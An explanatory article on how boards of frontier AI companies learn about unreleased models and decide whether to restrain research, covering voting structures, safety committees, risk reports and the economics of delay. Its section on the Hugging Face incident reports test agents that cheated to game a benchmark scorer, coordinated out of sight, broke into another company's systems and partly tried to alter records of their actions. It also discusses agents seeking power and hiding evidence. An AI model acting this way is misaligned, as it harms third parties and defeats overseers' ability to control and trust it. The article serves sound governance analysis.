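# How boards of directors oversee AI development: what they learn about frontier models and when they restrain research

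## Who can tell an AI company to stop?

A handful of companies build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and xAI develop large models as well. Management, meaning the chief executive and other executives, runs such a company from day to day. The board of directors has legal authority over the company, and it normally appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders choose the directors, or in some AI companies a nonprofit or a trust does. Regulators and courts can halt a company's work from outside. Inside the company, only the board, or whoever can replace it, can give an order that management cannot refuse.

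### What a board does

Most directors have other jobs and meet several times a year. They leave running the company to management, including hiring, research plans, product design and ordinary spending, and management reports to them on results and the main risks. A board acts collectively, normally by majority vote at a meeting, so no director can give the staff orders alone.

A board's bluntest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The directors had the legal right to act but lacked the support of the employees and investors the company needed.

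Boards also approve the budget and any transaction above a certain size. This matters more in AI than in most software businesses because a frontier model needs enormous computing power, which companies contract for years ahead. Anthropic disclosed computing purchases and leases of more than $70 billion over twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A board that turns down such a contract limits what the company can train later, without having to judge any particular model. Once management has signed, the board has much less ability to limit training this way, because the company owes the money whether or not it trains anything.

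A board can set policy by adopting rules, or telling management to write them, on which tests a model must pass, what safeguards it needs and who makes the final decision. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for judging dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, the chief executive or a substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

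A board can also delegate a subject and some of its authority to a committee, a small group of directors that usually works under a written charter. Audit and executive pay committees are standard in listed companies, but AI safety committees are new. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

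When a company announces that its "safety committee" has approved a model, it matters whether the members are directors or employees. OpenAI has one group of each kind, with similar names. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it can require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group consists of staff who assess a model's risks and recommend safeguards to management. They work for the chief executive, who can overrule them but not the Foundation's directors.

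### Directors, observers and trustees

An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. This independence is meant to let directors disagree with the chief executive without risking their careers, but they can still have a financial stake in the company. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 9,410 shares in his name, worth about $780,000 at the IPO price of $83. A charitable fund he established had also expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock.

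Anthropic applies a stricter rule to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose a majority of its directors. They get no shares, but they are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg, a reporter on AI and business. Weinberg's source added that the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

A board observer may attend meetings and see the papers but has no vote. OpenAI relies on the role because it has two boards, one for the Foundation and one for OpenAI Group, which runs the business. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. He has what the memorandum calls "full observation rights" on the Group's board. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he can attend all its meetings and see what it learns about AI safety decisions.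 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer.

Most of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Keeping Kolter off the commercial board partly addresses her concern, but it also means he has no vote there.

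### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of ...", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

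In practice, this corporate form mostly gives directors discretion. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says it allows a board to pursue profit and the public purpose together. The three advised Anthropic on the trust's design, so they know the intention well but are not neutral about it. Directors must balance these interests, but the duty does not fix how much weight each gets, so a director can cite the public purpose to delay a profitable model or shareholders' interests to release it. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, but the warning does not oblige anyone to do so.

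### Votes and ownership

Shareholders own the company but do not manage it. They elect directors, usually once a year, and vote on a few other matters, such as mergers and changes to the company's charter. Even a shareholder with most of the votes has no authority, as a shareholder, to order a training run stopped. Shareholders who want one stopped have to elect, or threaten to elect, directors who will give the order.

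In the simplest arrangement, each share carries one vote, so a person who owns 10% of the company has 10% of the votes. Many technology companies instead issue several classes of stock with different voting rights. Suppose the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction *x* of all the shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is 10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*). This reaches one half when *x* is one eleventh, so a founder can sell more than 90% of the company and still decide every ordinary election.

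According to Weinberg, Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Musk has even more voting power at his rocket company, SpaceX. It acquired xAI before selling shares to the public in June 2026, so the people who can overrule xAI's management are now SpaceX's directors and shareholders. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that he held 85.1% of the voting power at the time of the filing. An earlier letter from overseers of investment funds put his share at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity.

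The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX that holders of its ten-vote Class B shares, voting separately, would also elect 51% of the directors as long as any of those shares remained (CII, 2026). Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, according to Fortune (2026). Since Musk controls that vote, SpaceX's directors lack the power to dismiss the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors used in 2023.

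Anthropic separated votes from ownership by another method. There are five classes of its common stock, and only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Its parts work as follows:

- Class A is the ordinary stock, with one vote per share.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors and has no economic value.
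- Class F is a single share belonging to a company that the seven co-founders set up. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and again no economic value.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, who may vote on a few limited matters.
- Class N is mainly for strategic business partners. It shares in the profits but generally has no vote.

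Anthropic closed its offering on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). After the offering, each of the seven founders owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock, or about 22% together. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven directs the single Class F share, so four people can decide how 50.1% of the votes are cast. In a general vote, that share would outvote all the Class A holders combined.

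Unlike Musk, the founders cannot use their majority to choose most of the board, because the trust appoints four of the seven directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to act through those directors.

Anthropic and SpaceX are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the usual requirements, including having a nominating committee made up of independent directors. According to The Standard, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

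### The six companies compared

The table shows who has formal control at each company. Entries marked 2025 predate the 2026 proxy statements, which listed companies send to shareholders before the annual vote, so anyone relying on those entries should check them against the newer statements. Google and xAI appear under their parent companies, whose boards have authority over them.

| Company | Who elects the board | Which body oversees safety | Who holds most votes |
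|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | The Foundation, on the choice of directors; it owns 26% of the equity |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven directors); shareholders (three) | Safety and risk committee of the board | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% on general matters |
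| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders | Audit and Compliance Committee, as part of general risk (2025) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together just over half (2025) |
| Meta | Shareholders | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, as part of general risk (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share (2025) | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee (2025) | No single holder (2025) |
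| xAI (SpaceX) | Class B holders (51% of directors); all shareholders (the rest) | SpaceX's full board, unless it has delegated the task | Elon Musk, with about 85% at the filing of May 2026 |

OpenAI is the only one of the six that is neither publicly traded nor part of a publicly traded company. Business Today reports that Altman said OpenAI had delayed its own public offering to address safety concerns. Private companies publish far less about their internal affairs, and Aprill complained that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company like OpenAI is governed. OpenAI's governance arrangements are known mainly through its agreements with state attorneys general.

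### Training, internal deployment and public release

An order to stop can apply at three points in a model's life cycle, and a board with power over one of them may have little over the others.

A model acquires its capabilities through training, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. A board can refuse to fund a training run, limit its size, or have it paused. If the board refuses at the outset, the model never exists, so nobody can steal or misuse it. But directors have to decide before anyone can test the finished model, using forecasts of what it will be able to do.

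Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Employees may have it write software, run experiments or help build its successor. Restraint at this point means limiting who may use the model, for which tasks, and with what access to the company's computers and the internet. Customers and the press notice nothing, so a company can loosen these limits without any outside reaction.

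Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that capabilities might climb very quickly if AI systems could do all of the research that produces better AI systems. Each improvement would supply more and better automated researchers for the next one. He thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years, but he calls his forecast extremely uncertain. The loop he describes doesn't depend on a public release, so a company could repeat it many times with a model that no customer had used.

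A company can release a model publicly by offering it as a service or by publishing its weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. It can withdraw a service, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Release has a date, which gives directors a natural occasion to ask for test results and to say no. Kolter describes his committee's power in terms of release, saying it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The committee's authority to require changes to safety procedures may reach beyond release, since those procedures can also cover training and internal use.

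The three points overlap. Staff often work with early versions while training continues, and companies keep training models they already sell. Directors who first hear of a model when management proposes to release it can still block the release, but by then the company has built the model and may have been using it for months.

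## Why would a board restrain research inside the company, and why might it refuse?

A board has reason to restrain research before release only if a model can do serious harm while still inside the company. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking, so a board that reviewed only releases would have had no chance to stop it.

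### The Hugging Face incident

The models were working as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with software tools. Their task was ExploitGym, a hacking test that requires each agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert until three days later, and on 20 July the company connected its own agents to the attack.

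OpenAI let three outsiders spend a total of six days at its offices investigating how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

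The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common motive was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most agents had already obtained the correct code by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did nothing for their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. The others broke into a third party's systems to get a test result, though no human had told them to.

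OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its customers get, to learn what the models could do. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A model can therefore be more dangerous in the company's own tests than in the products it sells. The result also suggests that directors have much less drastic options than stopping the work.

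OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, and almost all the data came from one week. The investigators took no payment, but they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, and that the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

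OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. The damage was small compared with the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers. The incident is good evidence that unreleased models can take harmful actions nobody authorised, but much weaker evidence of how bad the results could get.

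### Theft and loss of control

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards the company built around its own service. Anthropic (2026) cites a judgement by RAND, an American research organisation, that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* cites reports of a lesser breach, in which unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld the model from wide release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. This kind of breach is less serious than the theft of a model's weights because the company can still cut off the users' access.

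If a company can't protect a model from the people most likely to steal it, the surest defence is not to build it yet. Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that protecting model weights from state-backed attackers within about two years would mean pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed Anthropic doing either unilaterally.

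Restraint could also matter because AI systems are taking over more of the research that produces their successors. Christiano estimates that within six months of AI research being fully automated, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in the almost ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies train agents to earn as much reward as they can, and he thinks this could lead the agents to seek power and hide the evidence if doing so earns more reward. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and says these are subjective beliefs not based on a precise model.

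The Hugging Face incident partly supports his concern. The agents cheated to earn a better score, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. But Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and the attempts that his team found did not change the original records.

### Harm to people outside the company

A company that weighs risks against its own profits will take too many if others bear part of the losses. Economists call this an externality, as with pollution. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, but it had to detect the intrusion, contain it and work out what had happened. It also reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious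 intent. The Record expected the incident to raise questions about who is liable for such damage.

Just Security's article argues that the public should not have to depend on the "moral restraint of corporate leaders" when banks, power grids and hospitals are at stake. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither law lets a regulator halt a model's deployment, a power the article proposes adding. Until regulators have that power, people outside the company depend largely on its management and directors to consider harms that the company may never pay for.

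### Reasons to carry on

The most common objection is that rivals will not stop. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but fears that the other will cheat. If some rivals do not want mutual restraint, setting an example will not persuade them.

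Others make the same argument about countries. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that some opponents of a slowdown argue that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down.

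Companies also say they need frontier models to do useful safety research. Karnofsky points out that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, which makes them hard to study in advance. In its policy, Anthropic warns that if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", as quoted by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, so a company may add to the danger it wants to study.

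This argument supports having a frontier model more than it supports training the next one as soon as possible. When Anthropic postponed a large training run in November 2026, it moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, and the company could still study its existing models.

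Directors may also lack the expertise to decide. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, for example, are the head of a drug company and a former White House official. The technical choices can be subtle. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when the task got hard. A director who has never trained a model would struggle to judge how to make that trade-off.

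Boards can recruit experts. Christiano said he hoped to provide expertise when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. But specialists disagree, and Anthropic says the science of testing models is not developed enough to give definitive answers. When tests are inconclusive, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Directors are no less able to make that decision than engineers, provided they receive an honest account of the uncertainty.

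Delay also costs money. OpenAI said its response to the Hugging Face incident, which included pausing some training, came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company has to keep paying for the computing power it has contracted, and researchers who want to build the most capable models may leave for a rival that is still training them.

Anthropic's experience is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training for its next model until at least January 2027. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays", yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. This was only one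 movement in a share price, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. Amodei also says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, so restraint may attract some staff as well as drive others away.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once tried to settle these questions in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The original text said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' growth outpaced the safety work, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

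Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured growth over regulation, and said that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to meet alone.

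It also gave a more technical reason, which was that Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

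Karnofsky thought the pledge was also distorting these judgements. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would oblige Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call. He is defending his own work, but the problem he describes is serious for any board, because an automatic stopping rule gives the people who assess risk a reason to report less of it.

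Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety pledges were worth anything. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting high risk but justifying carrying on would not provoke the same response. They also suggested that Anthropic could have required its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability.

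The old pledge was weaker than many people had believed. It had an escape clause, which by the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that the company would ever pause, came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. One reason was that the new version requires regular risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the company justifies going ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that already exists.

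Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run, though no rule required it to. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the decision. After withdrawing the pledge, the company could still restrain its research, but it could decide for itself when to delay and for how long.

### When is delay worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes severe harm and *L* the loss if it does. Let *r* be the share of that risk which a delay would remove, for instance because the company uses the time to improve security. Some of the benefit may disappear because rivals proceed anyway, and *s* is the share lost in this way. If the delay costs *C*, it is worth it on average when

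*p* × *L* × *r* × (1 − *s*) > *C*

In an illustrative case, the loss is $500 billion, a delay costs $3 billion and removes 40% of the risk, and rivals make no difference (*s* = 0). If *p* is 1%, the delay prevents an expected loss of $2 billion, which is less than it costs. If *p* is 2%, it prevents $4 billion and is worth it. It breaks even at 1.5%. Given how uncertain Anthropic is about its own tests, it is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell 1% from 2%.

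A six-week delay could plausibly cost a large developer $3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or roughly $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a new model would have raised revenue by 40%, the delay would forgo about $3 billion in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, but a fuller calculation would also include what the public loses by waiting, such as medical advances.

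Much of the public argument is about *p*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and President Trump called the danger a "hoax", as CBS News reported. Christiano's 4% estimate for the next year is well above the break-even point, but it does not fit neatly into the formula because it covers the risk from AI development as a whole, which one company's delay could reduce only in part. He also thinks most people could die, and no sum of money sensibly represents that loss.

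Rivals matter through *s*, the share of the benefit of delay that is lost because others proceed. If *s* is one half, the expected saving at *p* = 2% falls from $4 billion to $2 billion, and delay is no longer worth it. The size of *s* depends on the kind of harm. It is close to zero for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, because a company that holds back its own agents prevents them from breaking into someone's systems, whatever its competitors do. It is higher for theft, because a thief may find a similar model elsewhere. For loss of control through automated research, it could be close to one, since a rival that automated its research first would expose everyone to the same danger. If a careful company loses its lead to a reckless one, *s* could exceed one, and the delay would make the world less safe. Competition is therefore a much better reason to refuse a long halt to automated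 research than to refuse a few weeks of work on the safety of internal tests.

The calculation so far includes the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A company looking only at its own finances would count just the part it expects to bear. The table uses the same $500 billion loss, 40% reduction in risk and $3 billion cost.

| Chance of severe harm (*p*) | Benefit lost to rivals (*s*) | Share of the loss the company bears | Expected saving to the company | Does delay pay for the company? |
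|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% | $2bn | No |
| 2% | 0 | 100% | $4bn | Yes |
| 2% | 0.5 | 100% | $2bn | No |
| 2% | 0 | 25% | $1bn | No |
| 8% | 0 | 25% | $4bn | Yes |

A company that bears a quarter of the loss gains from delay only if *p* is above 6%. If *p* is between 1.5% and 6%, delay would benefit society as a whole but not the company. The company's share may be less than a quarter. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, which would cover 26% of a $500 billion loss if a court made it pay out all of that money. But a court might find that it owed nothing. A fall in the share price would also hurt shareholders, which could raise the company's share of the loss. Directors of a public benefit corporation may count losses to outsiders when they make this decision.

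## How does a board find out what an unreleased model can do?

Directors can weigh the harm a model might do to outsiders only if they know what it can do. Employees, not directors, run the tests, interpret the results and write them up, and management normally decides what to do before the board receives anything. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive stands between the people who test a model and the directors who could stop it.

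### From a test to a finding

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Staff give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and score its answers. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting good performance out of the model. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 10% of attempts. If the testers allow ten independent attempts and count any success, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both numbers are correct, but a director who saw only one could badly misjudge the danger. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

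Someone also has to judge what the test scores mean. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Directors who saw every score would still have to make that judgement. A board cannot easily settle the matter beforehand by choosing the tests, either. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them first.

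### OpenAI's route to the committee

OpenAI introduced the current version of its safety rules in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting them by August 2026, but two weeks later it still applied the existing framework to Astra, a new model. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

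OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires testing of any frontier model the company plans to release, and of any agent meant only for internal use if it is a substantial advance in capability. Staff compile the results in a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group.

Originally, OpenAI's Preparedness team did most of this work. The first version of the framework made the team responsible for testing models and sending the advisory group regular reports with the latest evidence and recommended changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

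The two sides agree that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different dangers. Constantin worried that no single team had the whole picture any more. The Hugging Face attack shows why that could matter, because it took both hacking skill and a willingness to act without permission. A specialist in one might not see how dangerous the combination was, so Jain or the advisory group would have to put the findings together.

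OpenAI's framework has two risk thresholds. The company will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Critical finding therefore gives directors a reason to ask about internal research as well as the product.

Astra was the first model to reach the higher threshold. OpenAI initially said that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed this while the model was still unreleased, when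 a warning is most useful to a board.

The chief executive or a substitute can accept or reject the advisory group's recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can require reports and other information from management, so it should be able to get the raw results, but it has to know what to ask for. A director who has heard that a model is "below the threshold" may have no reason to ask how many attempts the testers allowed.

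OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different precautions for research, internal deployment and public release. It provides that the Safety Advisory Group may review a determination, with oversight by the committee. The word "may" leaves management some choice over which findings are passed on, and directors are least likely to hear about those that management considers routine.

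### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic sends its directors a more clearly defined document. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. A new release does not by itself require one. Each report covers all publicly available models, and any internal model that Anthropic has determined poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

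The report then goes through these steps:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and write a draft, including test results for each model.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.
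4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The internal feedback may be the most valuable part, since it shows directors what critics inside the company thought was wrong with the assessment. Directors also see the test results that the experts chose to write up, but the policy does not require management to hand over full records of the tests. Management must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who might notice if it were misleading.

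Directors normally receive all this after the decision, but the board and trust must themselves approve any report that relies on comparisons with rivals.

The timetable leaves another gap because a report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic could start using a new internal model on 2 January and leave it out of a report published on 31 January that describes the company as of 1 January. The next regular report might not appear until 31 July, nearly seven months after the model came into use. Anthropic would then have to explain the decision and say whether it still looked reasonable.

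If an internal model is significantly riskier than any Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis sooner, within 30 days of determining that the model is riskier. The people who make that determination control when the 30 days begin, even if staff are already using the model.

Since April 2026 the policy has required regular briefings for the trustees on training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. The Financial Times has reported that they also receive advance notice and hold regular meetings. Advance notice could be more useful than a prompt copy of a finished report, because the trustees could object before management decides. Its value depends on which decisions it covers and how early it comes.

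The trust can also ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic may not choose an organisation with a financial interest in the company, or individuals with close personal ties to its staff. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report within a week of the board and trust receiving theirs, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Directors may therefore have to form a view before they see the outside criticism. Anthropic says it eventually wants them to see the criticism first.

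Without such a request, a review is required only if the public version omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund call this "a very high bar". A board that wanted an independent opinion before a model reached it would have to arrange one or persuade the trust to request one.

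| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under revision | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
| What triggers a report | A planned release, or a major advance in an internal agent | Three to six months passing; a significantly riskier model brings a separate analysis |
| Who writes it | Staff who test the model | The company's own experts |
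| Who decides | The chief executive or a substitute, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What directors receive | Oversight of decisions, and further information on request | The decision, the report and internal feedback, normally after approval |

### What an observer gets to see

Attending board meetings as an observer is another way to learn about a model. Many companies reserve the right to exclude observers from sensitive discussions, so Zico Kolter's "full observation rights" at OpenAI Group are useful. But they only let him see what the Group's directors see, so if management has not told the directors about a model, he will not learn about it from their papers.

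Zico Kolter has other sources of information through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which he chairs. When The Independent described the committee in late 2025, it had four members, and the other three also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Sam Altman had left the committee in 2024, so its members could discuss his decisions without him. They still depended on his employees to tell them what the models could do.

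Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, said he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff". Committee staff could read the records of a test, or rerun it with more attempts, and report to Kolter without going through management, whereas four part-time directors could do this occasionally at best.

At Anthropic, the trustees who attend board meetings can ask questions and watch how directors respond to management, but much of what they hear comes from the executives whose work they are meant to check.

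### Why the chief executive's position matters

A chief executive who controls what a board hears can mislead it without lying. He can describe an ambiguous result as reassuring, or leave it until the next meeting because staff are still investigating. The people who write the reports also have a reason to please him, since their pay and promotion depend on him. OpenAI's earlier board received no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch.

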